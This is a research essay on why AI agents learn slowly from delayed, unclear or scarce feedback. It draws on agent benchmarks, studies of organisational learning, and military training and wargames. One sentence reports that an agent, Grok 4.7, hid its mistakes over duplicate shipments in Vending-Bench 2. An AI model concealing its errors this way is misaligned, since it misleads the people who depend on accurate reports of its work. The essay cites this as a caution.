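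A second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic hasn't published comparable success rates. It says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. But "leading" means doing most of a task under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Still, a lead by Anthropic can't explain the ratio of 33, because that figure compares OpenAI's models with themselves.

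The third objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to use data it has no permission to open. If one in five tasks were impossible, the October success rates would imply an 80% horizon of about 46 minutes on the rest, instead of 17 minutes. That correction is large, but far too small to close a 33-fold gap. The 80% horizon would reach nearly five hours only if about half the tasks were impossible.

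### Code that passes its tests

Unlike OpenAI's success rates, a study that METR published in March 2026 compares two ways of judging the same work. METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects whether they would merge agents' bug fixes into the official code. The maintainers reviewed 296 fixes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Nearly all the fixes had passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

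The maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' fixes that passed the automatic tests. METR had allowed for the maintainers' inconsistency by including 47 fixes written by people that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of those, so METR divided the agents' approval rates by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, the agents' success rate was still about 24 percentage points lower than in the automatic tests.

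Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer could revise the code after a review. METR thinks better instructions and feedback would solve many of these problems, and doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on what the models can do.

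The study's newest models dated from late 2025. The evidence on whether the gap is growing is weak. Agents' scores from the maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their scores on the tests, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only the best model available at each time, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

### Freelance projects

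The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence that agents can improve quickly at work that people have to judge. Agents attempt projects that clients paid freelancers to do, and people decide whether each result is at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

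This rise suggests that agents can improve even at work a program can't check. The index doesn't show how Anthropic achieved it. Skills from checkable tasks may have carried over, or Anthropic may have trained the model with human or AI judges. Either would be a way to improve agents despite scarce feedback.

Progress is uneven, however. In the same results, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%, half of Fable 5.2's score. Fable 5.2 still did worse than the professional on most projects.

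Freelance work also leaves out some of what makes a company's own projects difficult. A client writes the brief for a stranger, so it has to contain most of what the freelancer needs to know. The judges can also assess the work as soon as it is finished. They can decide whether a logo looks professional, for example, without waiting to see whether it helps the client's business.

### Four explanations for the gap

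These findings test the slow-feedback explanation least, because evaluators also don't want to wait a year for a score. The maintainers could judge a fix as soon as they read it, and the philosophical arguments didn't take a year to score. Agents therefore fall short even when their work can be judged quickly. The findings support the prediction about unclear results but provide almost no evidence about slow ones.

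The difficulty of defining a reward fits several of the findings better. It is easier for a program to test whether a fix works than whether it suits the project's style, and the maintainers rejected some fixes for style alone. The Remote Labor Index suggests that developers can reduce this difficulty.

Part of the pattern may also reflect where developers have concentrated their training. In WeirdML V2, models write programs for unusual machine-learning problems. A program can score the results, yet Epoch AI found no acceleration on this test. It suggests that developers haven't focused recent reinforcement learning on that kind of set-up, but warns that it has too little early data to detect a change reliably.

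Missing context could explain much of Naam's gap. METR measures task length by the time newcomers need, while OpenAI may measure it by the time its own researchers would need, and they already know the code and the project's history. Kwa and colleagues found that insiders were 5 to 18 times as fast as newcomers when working on METR's own code. If the same is true at OpenAI, a 50% horizon of 2.4 hours for an insider would correspond to 12 to 43 hours for a newcomer, a range that includes METR's figure of 27 hours. Naam's ratio of 33 would shrink to between about two and seven.

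That conversion is rough, because the 5-to-18 range comes from a single organisation's code. If it is even partly right, the internal data are consistent with METR's. METR's horizon measures how an agent compares with a capable newcomer, while OpenAI's success rates measure how often it can replace someone who already knows the job. Better notes and a longer memory might then help agents more than additional training.

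Unreliable human grading can make agents look worse than they are, but it doesn't explain the merging study's result, because METR corrected for the maintainers' inconsistency. The correction would be too small only if the maintainers had been more likely to reject good work by an AI than by a person, and they didn't know which work was the AI's.

Automatic grading has errors too. OpenAI points out that a project's tests can be too strict, because programmers often write them to check for one particular fix rather than any valid one. METR checked for this by showing the maintainers some fixes that had failed the tests, and the maintainers found valid fixes for only one of 27 problems. On these projects, at least, the tests were far more likely to pass unacceptable work than to fail good work.

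Unreliable grading slows training even when researchers can correct for it in an evaluation. This is because an inconsistent judge makes each verdict less informative, just as luck does with the result of a product launch.

### A comparison that would separate them

Researchers would need to keep the work the same and change one condition at a time to separate these explanations. A company that runs online experiments may already have suitable records. Suppose it has tested 500 pairs of web pages on random groups of visitors and recorded which page in each pair led to more purchases after a day and which kept more customers after a year. Agents and the company's own experts could predict both winners for each pair, spending only a few minutes on each prediction.

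| Explanation | What to change | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Slow feedback | Ask for the winner after a year instead of a day | Agents fall further behind the experts |
| Hard-to-define reward | Ask which page experienced designers would prefer | Agents fall further behind the experts |
| Missing context | Give agents the company's notes on its customers and earlier tests | Agents catch up |
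| Unreliable grading | Replace one designer's opinion with a vote of ten | Agents' apparent shortfall on the design question mostly disappears |

The comparison with experts matters because the winner after a year is harder for anyone to predict. A page that does well on the first day may lose customers later for reasons unrelated to its design. If agents and experts both picked 70% of the one-day winners and 58% of the one-year winners, the drop would be weak evidence about how agents learn. If both started at 70% but experts fell to 65% and agents to 52%, the evidence would be stronger. With 500 pairs, chance alone could shift the comparison by several points, so researchers would want records from several companies.

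The experts may also have had little feedback on yearly results, so they could share the agents' weakness. A more direct test would be to train one copy of a model on the one-day winners of old experiments and another on the one-year winners, then test each on new pairs. If the second copy improved nearly as much as the first, after allowing for the extra noise, agents could learn about slow results well from records. Delay would then matter mainly because it limits how many finished cases a developer can collect.

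## How companies learn from few cases

A company that tests web pages may have records of 500 experiments, while one that launches products may have records of only five launches, each in a different market. Managers at the second company will still draw lessons from those five. If the lessons are sound, an agent can learn far more from a long project than from its final score alone. But an agent that copies the managers' methods will repeat their mistakes if the lessons are wrong.

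*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations learn from events that happen once or almost happen. Organisations study a single event in more detail and from several viewpoints, look at near-misses, and work out what might have happened instead.

### Getting more from one event

A product launch produces one overall result, but it may also include forty negotiations with retailers, a dozen missed deadlines and thousands of complaints. The company can learn from each of these, and it can ask several people what happened. If the sales team blames the price and factory staff blame a late change to the packaging, the company knows which records to check.

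Organisations focus this much attention on critical incidents. According to March and colleagues, an event can become critical because of its place in history, its effect on what people believe, or its power as a metaphor. None of these makes the event informative about the next decision. For example, people at a company may remember a launch ruined by a warehouse fire more than any other, yet learn nothing from it about pricing.

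Near-misses give companies more cases to learn from. *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations* (2025) defines them as unintended and potentially preventable departures from goals or standards that turn out to do no harm, such as two aircraft passing too close together. If an airline has one serious accident in twenty years and a near-miss every month, it has 240 near-misses to study for each accident.

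Near-misses are hard to interpret. March and colleagues observed that a narrowly avoided collision is evidence both that flying is dangerous and that the safeguards work. Many near-misses also go unrecorded. Most of the nurses interviewed for *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* said they never reported near-misses to their group. Some shared them on the messaging app WeChat, which warned colleagues but left no record that was easy to consult later.

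A company can also ask what would have happened if a rival had cut its price a month earlier. Armed forces do something similar in wargames. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, note that such hypothetical histories allow richer and less political interpretations than the real event does, but add errors because they are hypothetical. Simulated launches have the same trade-off.

March and colleagues judge these methods by their reliability and validity. Learning is reliable if people in the organisation come to share a stable interpretation of what happened, and valid if that interpretation helps them predict and control what happens next. A company's learning can easily be reliable without being valid, for instance if everyone agrees that a launch failed because of its packaging when the real cause was the price. March and colleagues don't promise that the methods will produce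 agreement, valid knowledge, better performance or even survival.

Learning from few cases also has a mathematical limit. Mossel and Ohannessian (2019), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that without further assumptions, a sample isn't enough to reliably estimate the total probability of unseen events to within a given percentage of its true value. Suppose a company has launched 20 products and never had to recall one. That record would be 98% likely if one launch in a thousand led to a recall, and still 54% likely if three in a hundred did. To tell the first risk from the second, which is thirty times larger, the company needs to know something about how products fail.

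### Superstitious learning

Levitt and March call it superstitious learning when people feel strongly that they have learned something but have misjudged how their actions affected the result. This tends to happen when the result would have been much the same whatever they did.

Suppose demand is so strong that 90% of launches succeed at any reasonable price. A company that starts with a high price has a 59% chance of five successes in a row. Its managers will probably conclude that high prices work, although they have never tried a low one. In a recession, every strategy fails, so the company keeps changing strategy and learns nothing about any of them.

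How a company defines success can have the same effect. If it always sets its sales target close to its latest result, beating the target becomes almost a matter of chance. People also interpret results to suit themselves. Levitt and March report that leaders tend to credit successes to their own actions and blame failures on others or outside forces, while supporters of a failed policy tend to say the company didn't pursue it vigorously enough.

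Agents in training have some protection against the error about strong demand, because they usually get extra credit only for attempts that beat other attempts at the same task. An agent that learns from real launches can't make this comparison, because there is only one launch in each market. Levitt and March recommend making fewer, larger changes, and not making several at once, so that the effect of each is easier to see. This is sensible for learning, but a company may not want to risk a whole year's sales on one large change.

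### What delay does to learners

In the beer game, a classroom exercise, each player runs one stage of a supply chain from brewery to shop. Orders and deliveries take time to arrive. A player whose stock runs low orders more, sees no effect, and orders again. When all the beer arrives, the player has far too much and stops ordering, which causes trouble for the supplier.

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), John Sterman found that players' decisions caused large swings in stock and departed systematically from the best strategy. He attributed the poor results to players not properly allowing for how their own orders would affect them later, which he called "misperceptions of feedback". Uncertainty about customer demand doesn't fully explain the swings, which remained when Croson and Donohue told all the players how likely each level of demand was (*Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip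 Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory*, 2006).

Fu and Gonzalez found, however, that players of the beer game improved significantly with repeated practice. This fits the bottleneck argument well, since players can restart the game within minutes.

Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman tried to isolate the effect of delay with a computer model. They started with a manufacturer whose managers could push employees to produce more today or give them time to maintain and improve the machines. Pushing employees raised output immediately, while the damage from neglected machines came later. The managers concluded that pressure worked and that the workers were lazy.

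*Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, which Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman presented before publishing a journal article on the subject in 2009, models a manager who divides a fixed amount of time among three activities. One division is best, and every step towards it improves the result. The researchers tested four learners of increasing sophistication over 240 periods. The table shows how well each did without delays, and how much each lost for every period by which it misjudged the delay of the most important activity.

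| Learner | How it learns | Share of the best payoff, no delay | Points lost per period of misjudged delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | Favours divisions that paid well before | 93.8% | 0.7 |
| Local search | Tries nearby divisions and adopts better ones | 97.4% | 1.2 |
| Correlation | Does more of whatever rises along with the payoff | 99.8% | 1.8 |
| Regression | Fits the correct formula to all its data | 99.7% | 2.6 |

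A manager who picked a random division and kept it would get 74.5% of the best payoff on average. If the true delay was long enough, all four learners did worse than that when they assumed that results were immediate. Many also settled on a poor division and stopped looking for a better one. Even the regression learner, which knew the exact form of the relationship, failed because it matched each result with the wrong decisions.

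Misjudging the delay mattered more than its length. Once the researchers controlled for this misjudgment, a longer delay had no clear effect on the two simplest learners and didn't hurt the regression learner, though the correlation learner lost 1.65 points per period. This is good news for agents, which can keep exact records of when they took each action. But the simulated managers received a new result in every period, so even a long delay left them with plenty of data. Rahmandad and colleagues also acknowledge that a fully rational manager would test different assumptions about the delay, which their learners couldn't do.

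Delay can also make the problem itself more complicated. Rahmandad's *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning* (2008) reports that complexity grows exponentially with the length of the delay, because past actions that haven't yet taken full effect become part of the current situation. If a company chooses between two prices every month and each choice affects sales for a year, this month's sales could reflect any of 4,096 different price sequences.

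Delayed feedback can mislead experienced people too. In *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, Rahmandad and Gary (2020) had experienced managers and members of the public run a simulated service firm. Longer delays pushed both groups towards strategies that brought quick results, even when these were worse. The managers were more confident in their initial beliefs, so they did worse than the public when the simulated business didn't match those beliefs. A language model also starts with strong assumptions about business, drawn from its training text, and slow results would do little to correct them.

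Delayed feedback does not always harm learning. *ManyClasses 1* compared immediate with delayed feedback in 38 college classes and found practically no difference in what students learned. The estimated effect was 0.002, and the study ruled out effects larger than about 0.05 in either direction. Students who get an answer back late still know which question it belongs to, but a manager looking at this month's sales has to work out which of the past year's decisions they reflect.

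### A company that learns like an agent

*From T-Mazes to Labyrinths* (Denrell, Fang and Levinthal, 2004) models a company with the same mathematics that developers use for AI agents. The company makes ten yes-or-no choices, which gives 1,024 combinations, and only one earns any reward. In each period it can reverse one choice or leave everything as it is. It gets no hint of whether it is getting closer to the rewarded combination.

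After each move, the company updates its belief about how valuable that move was:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [R + γ Q(s′, a′)]

Q(s, a) is the believed value of action *a* in situation *s*, R is any immediate payoff, and Q(s′, a′) is the believed value of the best action in the next situation. The learning rate α is 0.2, and γ sets how much credit an action gets for leading to a situation the company believes is valuable. The company learns only from actual payoffs when γ is zero, but when γ is 0.9 it also learns from the payoffs it expects later, as an agent with a value function does.

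Suppose the payoff is 1 and all beliefs start at zero. When the company first finds the winning combination, its belief in the final move rises to 0.2. The next time it reaches the situation just before that move, its belief in the move that led there rises to 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.036. With more searches, the company learns the value of moves further back from the goal.

The first search takes more than 1,000 periods on average. After 100 searches, a company that learns only from payoffs needs about 192 periods, and one that also uses its expectations needs about 22. Most of the space it searches remains unfamiliar, but when it has any information, 92% of its moves bring it closer to the goal. Denrell and colleagues conclude that the company has learned only a few clues, but that these dramatically improve its average performance. They also find that a few repetitions help substantially.

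The number is small only by the standards of a simulation. The difference in improvement is largest between about the fifth and the twentieth search. If a period lasted a week, the first search alone would take about 20 years.

Denrell and colleagues also varied how far back the company assigned credit after each move. When it credited the previous 30 actions instead of only the latest one, it improved faster at first but levelled off at a worse result. Most of those 30 actions were random wandering, and crediting them made them a routine, which is a form of superstitious learning. Standard agent training also credits actions that didn't help, but it can average out the errors over many attempts.

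A company that will get only a few attempts may still be right to credit a success to many of its actions. It needs a way to reach the goal soon, and an inefficient routine is much better than having none. The same could be true of an agent that runs only a few launches, as long as it treats its early lessons as provisional.

Losing people who know their part of the routine can greatly slow a company's search. In one test, the company assigned credit 50 steps back, and halfway through the 100 searches Denrell and colleagues replaced about a tenth of its staff with people who knew nothing. The search time rose about tenfold, to more than 300 periods. It later fell slightly below what it would have been without the replacements, because the newcomers had broken some bad habits. Losing people who knew the steps close to the goal did the most damage. For example, knowing what customers want helps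 a firm more than knowing which technology to start with, because it lets the firm recognise a good product.

This model leaves out three complications of a product launch: the task changes, rivals react, and some early payoffs are misleading. Denrell and colleagues name all three omissions as limitations.

In *Organizational Learning as Credit Assignment* (2012), Fang later tested the related idea that organisations improve by gradually recognising the stepping stones towards a goal, and so need fewer steps to reach it. Simulations and experiments with human subjects both reproduced known features of learning curves, including differences in how fast organisations learn and how they adapt to new environments.

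Learning curves describe how costs fall with experience. Levitt and March give the standard formula, first fitted to aircraft production:

Cₙ = C₁ n^(−a)

Cₙ is the labour cost of the *n*th aircraft, and *a* measures how quickly costs fall. If *a* is 0.32, each doubling of output cuts the cost by about 20%. Going from one aircraft to two therefore cuts the cost by the same percentage as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so early cases are especially valuable. But a factory knows what an aircraft cost as soon as it is finished, while people at a company may argue for years about whether a launch succeeded.

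### Acquisitions, rockets and airlines

Companies rarely buy other companies, and the results are slow to appear and disputed, so acquisitions are a good real-world test of learning from few cases. Haleblian and Finkelstein (1999) studied 449 acquisitions and found a U-shaped relationship between experience and performance, in which companies with a little experience did worse than both beginners and companies with a lot. Acquisitions also went better when the target resembled earlier ones. Performance probably dipped because managers applied lessons from their first one or two deals to companies that were too different.

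Zollo and Singh (2004) studied 228 acquisitions by American banks. The number of earlier deals had no clear effect on performance, but banks that had turned their experience into manuals and other written tools did better.

Zollo's *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* (2009) tested for superstition directly, also in American bank mergers. The more highly managers rated the success of their previous acquisitions, the worse the next one performed. The effect grew with experience but was weaker in banks that had made more varied acquisitions or written down what they had learned.

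Confidence may not have caused the bad deals in these studies, because banks choose their own acquisitions, and a bank whose earlier deals went well may attempt harder ones. Still, superstitious learning would produce the same pattern, and agents that keep notes could be prone to it too. An agent that records "the high price worked" after one launch may follow that note in a market where it is wrong. Written lessons are safer if they include the evidence and the conditions in which they applied.

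Rocket launches are also rare and expensive, yet organisations seem to learn from them more easily. Madsen and Desai (2010) studied the orbital launch industry and found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly. Part of the improvement after a failure could be luck returning to normal, but some of it is probably real learning, because a failed launch is hard to explain away, instruments record what happened, and engineers understand enough physics to rule out most causes.

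The variety of failures matters too. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied accidents and incidents at American airlines from 1983 to 1997 and found that airlines whose earlier problems had a wider range of causes later had fewer accidents. When the causes varied, airlines looked more deeply into what went wrong instead of simply blaming the pilot. Mainly specialist airlines benefited, while airlines with a broader business learned more from other companies and from general improvements in technology.

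Rocket launches and acquisitions are both rare, but acquisitions are harder to learn from because their results are disputed and the causes of those results are poorly understood. The number of cases therefore can't be the only thing that matters. Product launches fall somewhere between the two, because they produce reliable sales figures but no theory explains those figures as well as physics explains a rocket's flight.

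### When a few cases are enough

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein explain when to trust an expert's intuition. The setting has to be regular enough for visible signs to predict what will happen, and the expert needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. Experienced firefighters can meet both conditions, while long-range political forecasters usually meet neither. Kahneman and Klein warn that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

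A manager who has worked on only five launches doesn't meet the practice condition, and neither would an agent with the same experience. Both would have to rely on deliberate analysis instead of intuition, so an agent doesn't need to learn well from slow results to compete with people. Levitt and March similarly argue that it is fairer to compare organisational learning with the realistic alternatives than with perfection.

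Analysis of a few cases works best with detailed records, and agents can have better records than managers do. An agent's log can contain every action and everything the agent saw when it chose that action, whereas managers have to reconstruct a decision from memory after they know how it turned out. But agents don't always use the evidence they have. The teams of agents that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied usually ignored the signs of their own errors.

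A theory of cause and effect makes each case more informative because it rules out explanations in advance, and the theory doesn't have to be complete. *How Do We Learn from System Dynamics Models* (O'Neill, Keith and colleagues, 2026) reviews 32 studies of people who learned by building or using models of complex systems. In one study, people who understood only the key relationships could still make good decisions. An agent running a product launch might therefore manage with a sound understanding of only repeat purchases and competitors' reactions.

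The review found little evidence from the field, however, that using models improves real decisions, and only eight of the 32 studies measured the quality of decisions. Learners' models remained far less accurate than experts', and better performance in a simulator didn't necessarily mean better understanding.

Comparable cases can make up for a lack of direct experience. A language model may have read about thousands of launches, far more than any manager has worked on. But it still has to judge which of them resemble the current one, and inexperienced acquirers seem to get that kind of judgement wrong. Many of the accounts may also repeat each other. Levitt and March warn that organisations overestimate how much independent experience supports shared lessons, and that some of what they learn from others repeats what they already knew.

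Finally, the cases have to include failures. Companies publish their successes more readily, so a model that learns from public accounts will be trained on too many strategies that worked. Companies sometimes neglect even their own records. Levitt and March cite research in which firms ignored the gap between an investment's projected and actual returns. Agents would make this problem worse if they hid their mistakes, as Grok 4.7 did with duplicate shipments in Vending-Bench 2. Even one false report could seriously mislead a company that has only five launches to learn from.

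## How armed forces learn between wars

An army can go a generation without fighting a major war, whereas a company may launch five products in ten years. When the next war comes, the enemy, terrain and weapons are usually different, so old lessons may no longer apply. A defeat can have many causes, from poor intelligence to bad weather, and nobody can refight the war with one of them removed. Armed forces therefore face an extreme shortage of useful feedback, and they have spent heavily on ways round it.

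Smaller wars don't necessarily test preparations for a larger one. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* points out that after 2001 American forces fought insurgents and terrorists, while their main development programmes prepared for war against a major power. Years of combat provided little evidence about whether those programmes would work.

### Innovating without combat

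Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) examines how armed forces change in peacetime anyway. In Rosen's account, respected senior officers notice that the world has changed and develop a new theory of how to win. They turn the theory into tasks that officers can practise and create promotion paths for those who do. The process relies on reasoning and promotion instead of results, and it is slow because the new specialists have to rise to senior rank. *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which questions parts of Rosen's theory, notes that such changes often take decades.

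One of Rosen's examples is the American aircraft carrier. In the 1920s, when the US Navy had almost no experience with carriers, wargame players at the Naval War College found that aircraft did the most damage when they attacked in one large group. Joseph Reeves, who had taught tactics at the college, took command of the fleet's aircraft in 1925 and had the Navy's experimental carrier operate about three times as many planes as before.

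War supplies more feedback, but Rosen argues that this helps only if a force measures the right thing. For example, a submarine force that judges itself by the number of warships it sinks can become very good at sinking warships, even if sinking the enemy's oil tankers would end the war sooner. Similarly, an agent trained on the wrong reward can become good at the wrong thing.

### Missile tests that misled

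Between wars, tests and exercises have to provide most of the feedback, and they can be badly wrong. *Adapting to Disruption* (Angevine, 2020) gives the example of the Sparrow, a radar-guided missile that American fighters carried in Vietnam. Early tests had produced kill rates of 80–90%, and the hit rate predicted from later tests was 71%. Between 1965 and 1968 pilots fired about 330 Sparrows and shot down about 27 aircraft, a success rate of 8%.

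Nearly all the tests had used drones that flew at high altitude without manoeuvring, and many of the drones had artificially strengthened radar reflections. The missiles had also been handled with unusual care. When a missile failed, the testers blamed poor maintenance or a badly run test, so they dismissed results that could have corrected their judgement of the missiles.

Pilots' training was unrealistic too. The Air Force had cut its yearly losses from 824 aircraft in 1951 to 262 in 1965 by emphasising safety, including strict limits on manoeuvring. Pilots also practised air combat only against aircraft like their own. The limits saved lives in training, but pilots first met smaller, more agile opponents in combat.

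### Topgun

In 1968 the head of the US Navy ordered Captain Frank Ault to find out why its pilots were shooting down so few North Vietnamese MiG fighters, and how to triple their performance. Ault's report concluded that there was no single cause. Its recommendations included a school for air combat, which the Navy opened in California late that year. At Topgun, as it became known, experienced combat pilots taught students to fight aircraft that resembled MiGs in size and performance. More than 200 naval aviators had attended by mid-1972.

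The United States stopped bombing North Vietnam in late 1968 and resumed in 1972, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. The Air Force, which had concentrated on improving its equipment, is an imperfect control group. The table uses Angevine's figures for MiGs shot down and American aircraft lost to them.

| Service | Late in the first campaign | January 1972 to January 1973 |
|---|---|---|
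| Navy | 9 for 6 losses (1.5 to 1) | 24 for 2 losses (12 to 1) |
| Air Force | 27 for 24 losses (1.1 to 1) | 48 for 24 losses (2 to 1) |

The earlier figures cover October 1967 to October 1968 for the Navy and October 1967 to March 1968 for the Air Force.

Luck alone probably doesn't explain the Navy's lead. If its true odds in 1972 had been 2 to 1, like the Air Force's, the chance of two or fewer losses in 26 results would have been about 1 in 400. But the exact ratio means little, because two more losses would have halved it to 6 to 1.

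The services also differed in much besides training. The Navy had a better version of the Sidewinder, a heat-seeking missile, which made 23 kills in 50 firings. The Air Force's latest version made four kills in 31 firings. Navy pilots made 23 of their 24 kills with Sidewinders, while Air Force pilots made 30 of their 48 with the unreliable Sparrow missile. The choice of missile was partly a result of training, since Topgun's instructors told students to avoid the Sparrow.

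Navy pilots were also more experienced. The Navy kept sending the same pilots back, while the Air Force would not send anyone on a second tour until every pilot had done one. By June 1968, Air Force fighter pilots over North Vietnam averaged 240 hours in their type of aircraft, down from more than 500 in 1965. The Navy's shipboard radar controllers also worked closely with Topgun graduates. After the Air Force opened a centre in July 1972 to warn its own pilots of approaching MiGs, its kill ratio improved to almost 4 to 1. According to HistoryNet, the two services also flew different routes, which affected their tactics and results.

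Angevine concludes that training was the key difference, and Air Force crews interviewed after the war also ranked it first. Training probably did matter a great deal, but these totals can't show how much of the improvement came from the school. Comparing Topgun graduates with other Navy pilots who had the same missiles and radar support would be more informative.

The Air Force later built its own version of this practice, a series of exercises called Red Flag. Research had found that most combat losses occurred in a pilot's first ten missions, so in 1975 a group of officers pushed for exercises that would let pilots fly the equivalent of those missions in training.

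### Reviewing a mock battle

Ground combat is even harder to learn from, because hundreds of people act at once and few of them see what decided the result. *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999) describes how the US Army tackled this. Until the early 1970s, umpires decided who had won a mock battle by weighing factors such as the size, speed and noise of an attack. The senior umpire then lectured the soldiers on their mistakes, which many of them resented.

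In 1973 the Army introduced a more objective method for small infantry units. Each soldier had a number on their helmet and a telescope on their rifle. To shoot an opponent, a soldier read the number through the telescope, fired a blank and reported the number to a controller, who had that opponent declared a casualty. Lasers and detectors replaced this system in the 1980s. The Army first used them at the National Training Center, in the California desert, where visiting units fight a highly trained opposing force while instruments record the battle.

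After each exercise, the soldiers hold an after-action review to discuss what happened, why, and how to do better. Morrison and Meliza give a fictional example in which the enemy destroys a tank platoon as it crosses open ground. The discussion reveals that a second platoon should have provided covering fire but reached its position late. In a case like this, a timeline of recorded movements might show that the second platoon had stopped too often on the way. The score would show only that the unit had lost, but the review lets soldiers trace much of the loss to the second platoon's halts, even though that platoon may have survived.

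Members of the opposing force can join the discussion and share what the losing side couldn't see. Some later training programmes divided long exercises into short segments, with a review about every two hours. Developers do the same when they split an agent's task into parts that can be checked.

Networked tank simulators made repetition even easier because trainers could quickly restart a battle. The simulators also recorded each vehicle's position, speed and ammunition almost continuously. But experts who reviewed an Army training plan judged that soldiers could practise only 35% of its tasks in the simulators.

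### How well reviews work

Early studies found that the Army's new exercises improved tactical skills, but the researchers didn't test the reviews separately. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli later combined 46 samples from military, medical and other settings in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013). They report that reviews improved performance by about 25%, or 21% without three unusually large results.

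The 25% is a gain in percentile points, so it doesn't mean that a gunner would hit 25% more targets. It corresponds to an effect of 0.67 standard deviations, which would move an average performer to about the 75th percentile of people who had no review.

A newer meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur also found that reviews help, especially when participants have an objective record of the event, such as a video, according to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021). Tannenbaum and Cerasoli had earlier found no clear advantage from video and similar aids. They also found that reviews with a facilitator did better, though few of their samples lacked one, while Keiser and Arthur found that teams did better when they led their own reviews.

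Most of this evidence comes from tasks that people can soon repeat. Forty of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 46 samples involved simulations, and the average review took 18 minutes. Many of the studies also didn't randomly assign people to reviews. *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance*, an experiment that retested people after about 12 weeks, describes earlier research on long-term effects as "meager". There is therefore a good case for reviewing exercises, but it is much less clear that reviewing one war helps an army win the next, which may come decades later.

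### Wargames

Armed forces can practise a whole war only in a game. Between the world wars, students at the US Naval War College repeatedly played out a war against Japan. The games cast doubt on plans for a dash across the Pacific and made a slower advance from base to base look better, which is broadly how the United States later fought. Admiral Chester Nimitz said after the war that everything except the kamikaze attacks had come up in the games.

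Nimitz gave the war games too much credit, because Japan's long-range torpedoes and skill at night fighting also surprised the Navy. Players can discover unexpected consequences of the weapons in a game, as they did with carrier aircraft, but the game can't include a weapon that its designers have never heard of.

In 2002 a much larger game, Millennium Challenge, led to a dispute over what a constrained simulation can prove. It was meant to assess new American ideas about how to win quickly, and it combined computer simulation with live forces, involving more than 13,500 military personnel at 25 sites. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing side, a fictional country resembling Iran. His account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), since declassified, lists the constraints on his side and rates how much each one mattered.

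The most important dispute concerned a missile attack on the American fleet. A retired naval officer judged that it had knocked out major warships and four amphibious ships. The controllers ruled that it had destroyed only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. According to Van Riper, the controllers based the losses on the "minimal ships needed" for the American side to continue. Staff then discovered that a modelling fault had prevented the fleet from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. The naval officer removed all the hits by those missiles, but this saved only one ship.

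Other rules favoured the American side. Van Riper's forces could not start major attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., because there weren't enough staff to run the game around the clock. The American fleet fired 117 missile interceptors of types that could not have been available in those numbers at the time the game was set. From 29 July the exercise director sent orders directly to Van Riper's forces, so the Americans no longer faced an enemy commander who could adapt.

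U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* nevertheless calls the exercise its "most extensive and realistic assessment" of the ideas so far. One of the command's admirals acknowledged some constraints but said they were meant to help the experiment run.

Restoring the ships made sense because thousands of people had come to practise later stages of the campaign, and an early defeat would have prevented that. But a victory that depended on the controllers' help was weak evidence that the new ideas worked. Developers face the same conflict when they use one simulator both to train and to test an agent, because restarting after a failure is useful in training, but the failure has to count in a test.

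Large games also take too many people and too much time to repeat often. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, 2026) describes the largest in the Naval War College's history, which took more than 700 people nine 20-hour days. AI agents could play a software version thousands of times. That would show how much the result depended on the players' choices and on chance, but every run would repeat the designers' mistakes about the weapons or the enemy.

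### Drawing the wrong lesson

When wars are rare, people tend to give too much weight to the ones they remember. Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), argued that leaders learn most from events they lived through, especially early in their careers, and from events with large consequences for their country. He also argued that they notice what happened more readily than why it happened. Ernest May's *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973) found that American officials often used the first historical comparison that came to mind instead of looking for a better one.

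In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong studied how such comparisons affected the American decision to escalate in Vietnam in 1965, and argued that the Korean War was especially influential. It suggested that American troops could save South Vietnam, as they had saved South Korea, but also that attacking North Vietnam too heavily could bring in China. Some officials thought France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a closer match, but their view did not prevail.

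Even a recent and well-recorded war can support opposite lessons. In the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Egyptian infantry with guided missiles destroyed many Israeli tanks. Some observers concluded that tanks were becoming obsolete. Others thought that Israel had sent its tanks forward without enough infantry and artillery to protect them. The losses fit both explanations, but a country would build a very different army depending on which one it accepted.

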